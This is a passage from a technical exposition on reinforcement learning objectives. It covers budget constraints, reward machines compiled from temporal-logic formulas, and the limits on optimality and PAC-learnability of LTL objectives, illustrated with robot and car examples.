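Budgets for a single run also reduce to ordinary rewards if the state records what is left. Suppose the robot has 10 pods for a day with 20 visitors. The state includes the number of visitors so far and the number of pods remaining, and the robot cannot serve when no pods remain. These two counts have at most 21 × 11 = 231 combinations. If an action uses an uncertain number of pods, Alice must block it whenever it could use more pods than remain. She must also block any earlier action that could leave the robot with no permitted choice.

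When costs are discounted, the remaining budget has to be divided by the discount factor γ after each step. With γ = 0.9, a cost on the next step counts only nine tenths as much as a cost now. If the robot has a budget of 2 and incurs a cost of 1, the remaining 1 therefore becomes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 on the next step.

An expected limit of 10 pods per day is a much weaker requirement than a daily budget of 10. All three of these policies satisfy it:

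| Policy for 20 visitors | Expected pods | Chance of using more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss one coin each morning and serve everyone or no one | 10 | 50% |
| Toss a coin for each visitor | 10 | 41% |
| Serve the first ten visitors | 10 | 0% |

The difference is serious if the cost is damage instead of pods. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out that an optimal policy under a limit on expected cost may mix rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. Their method records the accumulated cost in the state and penalises only the part of a run's total cost that exceeds the budget. In a simulated driving task, a version trained on the expected cost kept its average just below the budget, but many runs exceeded the budget and some used more than twice as much. The version that penalised the excess went over less often and by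 less, and gave up relatively little reward. Across sixteen navigation tasks, the method outperformed all the earlier methods it was compared with by a large margin. Alice can also change the budget without retraining the robot, because the budget is an input to the policy.

Recording the cost in the state does not remove every limit on an average. If Alice allows the robot to exceed its daily budget on at most 1% of days, the enlarged state shows whether today's total is over the budget, but the 1% is still a limit on an average. The best policy may have to randomise to exceed the budget on exactly 1% of days.

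### Is an expected limit a real goal?

One response to these results is that nobody really wants an expected limit. On this view, Alice has a rate at which she would trade pods for cups, and 0.5 is a clumsy way of stating it. If a pod is worth as much to her as a cup, she is indifferent between all the policies in the one-visitor example, and the tie at λ = 1 is correct. Otherwise, she should want the robot to serve always or never. Bowling and colleagues' results fit this view, since their definition of a goal excludes any that violates independence. The closed office also fits, because the robot there treats a visitor differently based on something that did not happen.

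The response is convincing when the limit is only a guess at how much weight to give pod use. Alice can check by imagining cups become twice as valuable. If she would then let the robot use more pods, she has a trade-off in mind, and a weighted reward expresses it better than a limit. If she would keep the limit at 0.5, she isn't trading at a fixed rate, and replacing the limit with a fixed weight would change her task.

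*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that limits are real goals, using the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Its claim that biological drives set minimum levels supports hard limits, which must hold in every life, better than expected limits, which need only hold on average across possible lives. An animal whose temperature is healthy on average across those lives can still freeze to death in one of them. A reward can express a hard limit if the state records the animal's temperature and reserves and some course of action is certain to keep them within bounds. A cap on the probability of death is an expected limit, but it is less obvious that the animal needs a cap instead of a trade-off between food and danger.

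Limits on expected use make more sense when many runs draw on one supply. Suppose Alice has 1,000 robots, each with one visitor, and a stockroom with 500 pods. A central controller could enforce the fleet's hard limit of 500 by recording how many pods are left. If the robots can't communicate, a practical substitute is to limit each robot's expected use to a little below 0.5 pods. At exactly 0.5, the fleet would need more than 500 pods almost half the time. At 0.46, it would use about 460, and the chance of needing more than 500 is below 1%. The randomising that looks arbitrary for one robot shares the pods across the fleet. No fixed price can replace it, because identical robots that all maximise the same price-adjusted reward have no reason to split into those that serve and those that decline.

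## Reward machines and tasks that end

A pod budget for a single day reduces to an ordinary reward once the state records how many pods are left. Errands with several stages also need a record of what has happened so far, and reward machines are a standard way to represent it.

### Why position is not enough

Suppose the coffee machine stands in a dead end. The robot starts on the only square next to it, and the office is two squares below the start. To deliver coffee, the robot must go left to the machine, come back, and go down twice. As before, a reward of 1 for delivery is not a Markov reward on position, because the last move earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it.

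No other reward on position would solve Alice's problem, because for every such reward, some optimal policy never delivers coffee. Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so the robot takes the same action each time it is on the starting square. If it goes left, it moves back and forth between the square and the coffee machine forever. If it goes down, it arrives without coffee. If it takes any other action, it walks into a wall and never leaves the square.

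Randomising helps a little, but no policy based on position alone delivers with certainty. A robot that goes left nine times in ten and otherwise goes down to the office fails only if its first move is down, so it delivers with probability 0.9. But it visits the machine nine times on average.

### The machine and a run through it

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of propositions, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". The machine consists of:

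- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which end the task
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are now true, and gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The labelling function L connects the machine to the office by giving each transition (s, a, s′) a label, which is the set of propositions that are true of it. In the general version of the definition, each machine state outputs a Markov reward function instead of a number. A general machine with one state can therefore express any Markov reward, and adding states lets the reward change as the task progresses.

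The coffee errand, with a ban on breaking decorations, needs two ordinary states and two terminal ones.

| Machine state | What the label contains | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Coffee machine, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | A decoration | Failed | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | Office, no decoration | Delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | A decoration | Failed | 0 |
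| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The four-move delivery runs through the machine like this:

| Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Coffee machine | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| Right | Empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| Down | Empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| Down | Office | u₁ → Delivered | 1 |

If the robot goes straight down from the start, its second move and label are the same as the last ones in the table. But the machine is still in u₀, so the reward is 0.

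### A reward with memory

To make the reward Markov, Alice pairs each environment state s with a machine state u. When the robot takes action a in s and reaches s′, the new pair is (s′, δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))) and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Both depend only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state. The result is an ordinary MDP, called the product of the environment and the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with the reward machine.

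A grid of 12 by 9 squares has 108 squares, and the product has 216 pairs of a square and a machine state, not counting pairs where the task has ended. The robot can now go left from the starting square in u₀ and down from it in u₁. Like adding the coffee bit, building the product is an optimality-preserving reduction that does not use the transition probabilities.

A reward machine is thus a kind of reward, one with a finite memory. The robot still maximises a discounted return, so Alur and colleagues' theorem about reaching a goal still applies.

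The main practical advantage is that the learning algorithm can use the machine's structure. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. An algorithm with access to the machine can also compute that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 in state u₁, and learn from both the actual and the hypothetical outcome. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that standard Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with this addition.

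Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each stage of the task, which can lead to a worse result. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 moves from the robot and 10 from the office, while another is 4 moves from each. With γ = 0.9, the first route is worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 and the second 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. But the policy for the coffee stage is trained to finish that stage as quickly as possible, so the robot goes to the nearer machine and takes the worse route.

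### From a formula to a machine

Alice can also write the errand as a formula and let a program build the machine. Linear temporal logic over finite runs, or LTLf, combines propositions using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators for time:

- X φ: there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
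- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.

*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) points out that X φ requires a next step to exist, so it is false on the last step of a run even if φ is always true. A formula can therefore identify the last step as the one where "X true" is false.

If c stands for the coffee machine, o for the office and d for a broken decoration, the errand is

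F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d.

A finite automaton is a machine like the one above, except that it accepts or rejects runs instead of issuing rewards. One way to build it is to work out, after each label, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy:

1. At the start, this is the whole formula.
2. After a label with c, it is F o ∧ G ¬d.
3. After a later label with o, it is G ¬d, and a run that stops here satisfies the formula.
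4. After any label with d, nothing can make the formula true.

Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the automaton, so the automaton has the same four states as the reward machine. Olivieri and colleagues describe an automaton built from a formula as a simple reward machine with two possible rewards.

The one difference is that G ¬d still applies after a delivery, so the formula becomes false if the run continues and the robot smashes a vase on its way out. Alice therefore has to decide when runs end. If they end at delivery, she gets the reward machine above, and discounting favours quick deliveries.

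Alternatively, every run could last exactly 100 steps, with a reward of 1 on the last step if the automaton accepts the run. Every successful run then has the same return, γ⁹⁹, so the expected return ranks all policies by their probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities. The state also has to record the number of steps taken. This translation is exact because the run has a fixed length, so it can't be used for formulas over infinite runs.

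### Why the automaton can be so large

*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes how many states an automaton compiled from a formula can need in general. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label, can need a number exponential in the length of the formula, and a deterministic one can need a doubly exponential number. A reward machine has to be deterministic because each history must lead to a definite reward.

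An example shows where the second exponential comes from. Everyone in the building has a badge with an n-digit binary number, and Alice wants the robot to end the day by serving someone it has already served that day. A formula of length roughly proportional to n² can express this by comparing the last badge with an earlier one digit by digit. But a deterministic automaton has to record the exact set of people served so far, because if two sets differ, some person belongs to only one of them, and serving that person last satisfies the formula only for that set.

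| Digits per badge | Possible badges | Sets the automaton must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |

These are worst cases. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes that the automaton is often quite small in practice and that scalable tools exist for computing it.

### A task no finite machine can express

Suppose the robot may collect any number of parcels and must then deliver exactly that many. No finite reward machine can reward this task correctly. A machine with N states cannot have a different state for each of the N + 1 parcel counts from 0 to N, so it must be in the same state after the robot collects i parcels as after it collects j, for some different i and j. If the robot then delivers i parcels and stops, the machine issues the same rewards in both cases, although the robot has completed the task only in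 the first.

If the robot can never collect more than 20 parcels, a finite machine can count them, so this limit applies only when the numbers are unbounded. The machine must still grow with the largest number it handles.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the limit by adding a stack, a list where the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. In their example, a robot finds treasure in a maze and must return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it when the robot reverses that move on the way out.

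The stack adds many states to the product. With four directions and at most ten recorded moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks. In the maze, however, the robot needs to see only the top symbol to choose its next move, and that symbol has five possibilities, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues compare this with machines that have counters. A machine with two or more counters can carry out any computation, but the number of combinations of counter values can be exponential in the length of the run.

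### First-order, symbolic and signal-logic machines

Other extensions keep the machine finite but allow richer conditions on its transitions. In *FORM*, Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) consider the task of visiting all the yellow checkpoints on a grid and then any blue one. An ordinary reward machine has to name each checkpoint and needs a state for every set of yellow ones already visited, so two yellow checkpoints require 4 states and ten require 1,024. If someone adds a yellow checkpoint, Alice needs a new machine.

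A first-order reward machine replaces all this with a single transition for "all yellow checkpoints visited", and the same machine works for any number of checkpoints. It still needs memory, so it keeps a buffer of everything observed since its last change of state. The reward is Markov only if the robot's state includes the relevant contents of that buffer.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function, objecting that designers have to write one for each environment and task. An ordinary reward machine that issues numbers cannot reward the robot for standing on a particular square unless that square has a label. The transitions in their machines depend on conditions on the raw state, such as "x is between 3 and 4". They prove that a version of Q-learning for these machines converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.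 But a condition on coordinates fits only one floor plan, whereas "at the coffee machine" still makes sense after someone moves the machine.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses events that depend on how a measurement changes over time. Signal temporal logic can express a condition such as "the cup's tilt has stayed below 10 degrees for the last three seconds". It also gives the margin by which the condition is met or missed, called robustness. If the largest tilt in that period was 8 degrees, the robustness is 2, and if it was 13 degrees, the robustness is −3. The machine can change state when the robustness crosses a threshold, and the robot can receive the robustness as part of its observation.

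### When the labels are wrong

All these machines assume that the robot can tell which events have occurred. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through a case with two coffee machines on 108 squares and a sensor that is right 99% of the time. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

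The probability is this low because the sensor can give false alarms on the many squares that have no coffee machine. The robot can keep a probability for each reward machine state, here about 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁, instead of trusting the sensor.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that a task with uncertain labels is equivalent to a partially observable MDP, where the agent cannot see the whole state, including the machine state. If the agent sees the full environment state, access to the true labels would not change its optimal behaviour, though it may make learning easier. If the agent sees only part of the environment state, the true labels can also change its optimal behaviour.

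Keeping probabilities does not help if the robot updates them incorrectly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to a certain cell containing gold. If it treats every dig there as independent evidence, the probability it assigns to having gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. But either every dig at that cell yields gold or none does, so the correct probability is still 0.3.

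In the experiments, robots that updated their beliefs this way dug at the same cell repeatedly. In a cleaning task, they often stayed in the foyer while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. Robots that treated each estimated label as certain often drove through a red light in reverse, with their only camera facing away from the light. The best method learned to estimate the machine state from the whole history, and did about as well as a robot with the true labels. All the robots received the true rewards during training, so someone has to know the true labels at that stage.

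Without such a source, the reward has to come from the estimated labels. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model labels camera images for a reward machine that a language model has written. The robot's reward is the change in the machine's expected total reward so far, given the probabilities of the machine's states. To limit false alarms, the machine includes physical preconditions. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened, a label that it is open cannot complete the task unless the machine has recorded the unlocking. In all three test domains, the method had higher success rates than earlier reward methods based on vision-language models. But the robot still receives reward for a mistaken label that meets the preconditions, and estimating the vision-language model's error rates requires some runs with correct labels.

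Umili and colleagues start with a known automaton and raw images, and use the rewards the robot receives to learn what the automaton's symbols look like. This removes the need to write a labelling function, but the rewards must come from a source that can already recognise success.

### What the compiled reward loses

Compiling a formula into a machine can make the task hard to read. "End the day by serving someone you have already served" is a short sentence, but with three-digit badges its machine needs at least 256 states. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues cite this loss of readability as one reason to use temporal formulas directly as events. Recovering a formula from an automaton is also difficult. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) notes that, for formulas using only future operators, earlier work had found no elementary upper bound on how much larger the formula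 might be, meaning no bound with a fixed number of nested exponentials.

Alice can still reuse the reward machine in another building, because it refers to "coffee machine" and "office" and needs only a new labelling function. The reward on the product is harder to reuse if she stores it as a table indexed by square and machine state. If someone moves the coffee machine, the table becomes wrong, although the formula and the reward machine are still right.

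The reward also contains less information for checking the robot's behaviour. A return of 0 could mean that the robot broke a vase, reached the office without coffee or never moved. If Alice keeps the formula, she can test each part on a recorded run and see which failed. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use separate evaluation formulas on complete runs for a similar purpose. The check is independent of training only if its labels are independent of the training labels. If the same faulty sensor supplies both sets of labels, a robot that delivers an empty cup can earn the reward and pass the check.

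## Temporal-logic formulas over infinite runs

A formula about runs of exactly 100 steps can be expressed exactly as a reward given on the last step. But many tasks have no last step. If Alice wants a car that never drives through a red light, or a robot that keeps bringing coffee for as long as it works, she needs a formula about infinite runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such formulas.

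### What the formulas mean

LTL has the same operators as its finite version, LTLf, except that every step now has a next one. Let p stand for "the car arrives at a petrol station" and r for "the car drives through a red light":

- X p: the car arrives at a station on the next step.
- F p: it arrives at a station now or at some later step.
- G ¬r: it never drives through a red light.
- (¬r) U p: it eventually arrives at a station, and drives through no red light before then.

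Combining operators gives two more kinds of task. G F p requires p to be true again and again without end, as when a car must keep returning to a station. F G p requires p to become true at some point and stay true forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses the task of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it as F G "up". The two formulas differ only on infinite runs, because on a finite run both mean only that p is true at the end (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*).

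An infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it. If the environment is random, a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and the agent should maximize this probability.

Le, Wagner and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The map has two places, a road and a station. On the road, the car can wait or drive to the station. From the station, it can only drive back. The formula is

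(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p).

The car makes no visit until some step when it does, and from the next step onwards it never makes another.

### Why no Markov reward captures "exactly once"

Le and colleagues prove that no Markov reward with a limit average has only correct policies as its optima:

1. Let w be the reward for waiting on the road. A car that visits the station once waits forever afterwards, so all but finitely many of its rewards are w, and its long-run average is w.
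2. A car that never visits the station gets w at every step, so its average is also w.
3. If every optimal policy visited the station exactly once, the highest possible average would be w. But then never visiting would be optimal too, which is a contradiction.

Nothing on this map is random, so knowing the transition probabilities does not help. Discounting does not help either, because every discounted Markov reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, and there are only two such policies here. One always waits and never visits the station, while the other drives there every time it is on the road and so visits infinitely often.

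A Markov reward can fail even when the task needs no memory. Suppose the car starts at a junction and must keep visiting stations forever. It can take a toll road or a side road. The toll road leads with probability x to a loop with a station at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The side road has a barrier that opens with probability y at each attempt. Once through the barrier, the car reaches a station and then returns to the junction.

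If x = 1 and y = 0, only the toll road satisfies the formula, so the average reward on the loop must be higher than the reward for waiting at the barrier. If x is slightly below 1 and y slightly above 0, the averages hardly change, and the toll road still has the higher one. But the side road then satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the toll road only with probability x. For example, with a reward of 1 per visit, x = 0.9 and y = 0.001, the toll road has an average of 0.9 and the side road about 0.001. The rankings differ because the average depends on how frequent visits are, while the formula only requires them to continue forever, however rarely.

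### From a formula to a reward machine

Le and colleagues also prove that reward machines with limit-average reward can express every LTL formula. Their construction is easiest to follow if Alice knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

A program first turns the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a run. An infinite run has no final state, so acceptance depends on which automaton states recur. The automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states (A, R). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in A infinitely often and every state in R only finitely often. The sets of runs that such automata recognise are called ω-regular objectives, and every LTL formula defines one.

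For the petrol station, the automaton has three states, "none", "one" and "several", which record how many visits the car has made so far. A contains only the state "one", and R is empty. The count never goes down, so a run is in "one" infinitely often only if the car makes exactly one visit.

Alice then forms the product by pairing each place on the map with each state of the automaton. The car starts at (road, none), reaches (station, one) on its first visit to the station, and then returns to the road at (road, one). A policy has the same probability of success in this product as in the original environment.

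An end component is a set of these pairs, with some permitted actions for each, in which the car can stay forever and get from any pair to any other. Under any policy, with probability 1, the car eventually stays in one end component and takes all its permitted actions infinitely often. The component is accepting if, for one of the automaton's pairs (A, R), it contains a state in A and none in R. The task is now to reach an accepting component and stay there. In the example, the only accepting component consists of waiting at (road, one).

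The obvious reward, 1 for every step in an accepting component, works for "exactly once" but not for G F p on the same map. Driving back and forth forever satisfies G F p, so the whole map is an accepting component. A car that waits on the road forever would therefore earn the full reward without ever visiting the station.

Le and colleagues therefore choose smaller accepting components that permit only one action in each state. For G F p, these actions are driving to the station and driving back. If the car takes any other action in the component, the machine moves to a dead state and gives no more reward. For "exactly once", a car that visits once has an average reward of 1, whether it arrives at step 5 or step 5,000, and any other car has an average reward of 0.

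This translation preserves optimality. With probability 1, a run's average reward is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 only if the run satisfies the formula. So no policy's average reward is higher than its probability of success. Conversely, any policy can be changed to follow the permitted actions once it reaches a chosen component, and its average reward is then at least as high as the original policy's probability of success. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of success. The translation is also robust, because a policy within ε of the best average is within ε of the best probability.

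The translation does not preserve the order of all policies. A car that waits an hour between visits satisfies G F p but gets an average of 0 because waiting is not a permitted action.

If Alice doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record every transition the car makes. It works out the accepting components from this record and updates them whenever the car makes a new transition. The machine eventually corrects any mistaken component the car stays in, because a car that stays within the same set of states forever will, with probability 1, make every transition that its actions there allow.

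This makes the machine much larger. Even the petrol station example has 18 conceivable transitions between pairs, so there can be up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different records. If Alice knows which transitions are possible, three states and a dead state are enough.

The machine reads places and actions as well as labels, so Alice can't reuse it unchanged on another map. Alur, Bansal and colleagues had already proved that some LTL formulas have no optimality-preserving translation to a limit-average machine that reads only labels.

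### Discounts that are close enough to 1

Many earlier methods also pair the environment with an automaton but use a discounted reward. LTL can express the task of reaching a goal, so the impossibility theorem for discounted rewards and goal states applies to these methods too. They give the right policy only if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The same problem arose with the shortcut to the office and the lobby with the slow door. Suppose a car can take either of two routes to a station. The first gets it there at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it permanently broken down. The second goes through a level crossing that opens with probability q at each step.

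If an immediate and certain visit is worth 1, the first route is worth 0.9 and the second is worth q/(1 − γ(1 − q)). The car should choose the second route for any q above 0, but the reward makes that route worth more than the first only if γ is high enough.

| Chance q that the crossing opens | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9877 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 |

Each environment has such a threshold, but it depends on probabilities the learner does not know. Yang and colleagues note this about two of the earlier methods. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that it is still unclear how to choose the settings that guarantee an optimal policy in practice.

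One variant that Le and colleagues discuss applies the discount only at steps with a positive reward. For G F p with a reward of 1 per visit, long gaps between visits then don't reduce the return. But a policy that never satisfies the formula can still get a higher return than one that usually does. With γ = 0.99, a policy that makes 300 visits and then stops gets 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 of the maximum return, while a policy that visits forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise never visits, gets only 0.90.

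### No guarantee after a fixed number of samples

Even with the right specification, the car has to learn a good policy from experience. The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Alice chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards.

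Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "The car waits for two steps" is finitary, but "exactly once", F p and G ¬r are not.

Their proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the car is at a fork with a barrier on each side. One side leads to a petrol station and the other to a ravine. Each time the car tries a side, that side's barrier opens with probability q, and otherwise the car stays at the fork. The car cannot tell which side is which until a barrier opens, so it has to guess. If it keeps trying the wrong side, it will end up in the ravine with probability 1, which is the worst possible result.

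The probability that N attempts all fail is (1 − q)ᴺ, and whatever rule the car uses to guess, it is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the probability of a bad policy at or below δ, the car therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − q).

With δ = 0.1, this is 161 attempts if q is 0.01, 1,609 if q is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if q is one in a million. No number chosen in advance is enough for every q. The result holds even if the learner can test any action in any state any number of times.

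The argument extends to every formula that is not finitary, because each has a run in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For example, a car that visits once and then waits forever satisfies "exactly once", but at any step a second visit would still violate the formula. Yang and colleagues attach the labels of such a run to the two environments, which turns the fork into a counterexample for that formula.

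They also tested several published algorithms on a version of the fork, with q between 0.1 and 0.001. For each algorithm, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times in ten increased sharply as q fell.

Translating the formula into a limit-average reward does not remove this problem, because limit-average rewards have no PAC guarantee either. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) illustrates this with the task of staying in one state forever. The task can be written as an LTL formula or as an average reward of 1 per step in that state. Either way, the learner must discover which action has a tiny chance of leaving the state.

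### Adding knowledge about the environment

One solution is to tell the learner something about the transition probabilities. Suppose Alice knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, and she tells the car. After 5,000 failed attempts at a barrier, the car can be fairly confident that the barrier never opens, because one that could open would stay shut for that many attempts less than 1% of the time.

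Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time. Under a stationary policy, a run of a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps T in which a run visits every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε, under any deterministic stationary policy. After T steps, a run has therefore usually visited every state that it will keep returning to.

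Their algorithm initially treats every unfamiliar action as leading to success, so the learner tries it. It samples runs of length T and, once it has enough data for an action, uses the observed frequencies instead. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the size of the environment, 1/ε and 1/δ. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best.

If Alice knows only the smallest transition probability, she can calculate a worst-case upper bound on T, but it may be too large to use. For ε = 0.05 and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is about 1,470 steps for two states and 44 million for six. The actual recurrence time may be much shorter.

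An algorithm can also report how good its policy is without guaranteeing a particular accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a method that returns the best tolerance it can establish in the time available. In the worst case, this tolerance is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Changing the formula

Alice can instead change the task to one with a PAC guarantee. She could add a deadline, for example, and require exactly one visit in the first 1,000 steps while ignoring everything afterwards. This formula is finitary, but a car that makes its one visit in time and returns to the station at step 1,001 now satisfies it.

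Discounted LTL gives each run a score from 0 to 1, rather than true or false, and attaches a discount factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator. F p is worth λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and 0 if it never does. G p is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if it never does. "Not" subtracts a score from 1, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and X multiplies the score by λ.

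With these rules, "exactly once" is worth λⁿ⁺¹(1 − λᵏ), where n is the step of the first visit and k is the number of steps between the first two visits. (If there is no second visit, λᵏ counts as 0.) With λ = 0.99, the scores are:

| Run | Satisfies the original formula | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| One visit, at step 0 | Yes | 0.99 |
| One visit, at step 100 | Yes | 0.36 |
| Visits at steps 0 and 301 | No | 0.94 |
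| No visits | No | 0 |

The third run breaks the original formula but scores much higher than the second, which satisfies it. (The table counts only the 300 steps strictly between the two visits.)

In discounted LTL, a contradictory formula can have a sensible-looking optimum. No run can both always avoid the station and eventually visit it, but the best plan is to stay away for about 69 steps and then go, which scores about 0.5 on both parts.

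Discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm. Alur and colleagues also prove that if all the operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine with a discounted reward captures the scores exactly. With several discount factors, the optimal policy may need infinite memory.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that any objective has a PAC guarantee if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For discounted F p with λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H = 459 is enough. For ordinary F p, no H is enough, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one of them succeeds. Discounted reward machines meet the condition, as does at least one of the earlier automaton methods with fixed discounts. These methods can therefore learn a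 nearly optimal policy for their own reward, but that policy may be wrong for Alice's formula.

### Learning without a deadline

A weaker guarantee is possible for the original formulas, namely that an algorithm running forever will eventually find an optimal policy, though no one can say in advance when. Le and colleagues prove this using their translation. In round k, their algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite total, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and every policy from some round onwards is optimal.

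*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) measures progress by regret, the total shortfall from an optimal policy over all training episodes. Each episode can add at most 1, so any algorithm's regret grows at most linearly with the number of episodes. The paper presents the first algorithm for LTL whose regret grows more slowly than linearly, so its average shortfall per episode tends to 0.

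Palasamudram and colleagues point out that such an algorithm can still produce bad policies infinitely often. For example, if it fails completely on episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is optimal on the rest, its regret is only 100 after 10,000 episodes, even though the failures never stop.

Other recent work focuses on reaching a goal, because every LTL task reduces to that. Alice first finds the states of the product from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. To find them, she only needs to know which transitions are possible. She then maximises the probability of reaching one of these states.

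The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues does not require the smallest transition probability as an input, because it tries successively lower values. In stage k, it assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for a tolerance and failure probability of 1/2ᵏ. Eventually, the assumed value is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic stationary policy and the next best. From then on, a policy within the tolerance must be optimal. As in the method of Le and colleagues, only finitely many stages fail.

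The worst-case bound on this gap is extremely small. With five states, two actions and probabilities that are all multiples of 0.1, it guarantees a small enough tolerance only from about stage 97. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, however, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one benchmark, the learner had an optimal policy long before it could show this, because the algorithm's bounds on the success probability did not start to close until about stage 16.

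This algorithm builds a model of the environment, which takes a lot of memory. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) introduces an algorithm that does not build a model. For each state and action, it stores only an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the state and action just used towards the highest estimate at the next state, without discounting.

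Standard proofs that such estimates converge use the discount to shrink errors. Chang and Bansal instead assume that the agent cannot avoid the end of a run forever, so the environment has no end components before the run ends. The expected time to the end then replaces the discount in the proof. If that time is at most 1,000 steps from any state, a full update with the true probabilities shrinks a suitably weighted error to at most 99.9% of its previous size. The assumption also rules out a robot that keeps waiting outside the office because going in later seems just as good.

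On the same nine benchmarks, a version that updates its estimates backwards from the end of each run converged every time. On the smallest benchmark, it needed 5 samples to bring the error below 0.01, while the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues needed 28 million. But three of the benchmarks contained loops that broke the assumption, so Chang and Bansal had to collapse the loops beforehand. They also stopped the runs by comparing the estimates with the correct answers, which a learner in a new environment would not have. They describe learning in arbitrary environments as the most pressing next step.

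### Lost meaning and lost guarantees

The options differ in whether they keep the original task and whether a fixed number of samples is enough to learn it.

| Specification | Are its optimal policies optimal for the original formula? | PAC guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula, not finitary | Yes | No |
| Limit-average reward machine | Yes | No |
| Discounted reward machine | Only if γ is high enough for the environment | Yes |
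| Discounted LTL | Not in general | Yes |
| Formula with a deadline | Not in general | Yes |
| Original formula and a known smallest probability | Yes | Yes |

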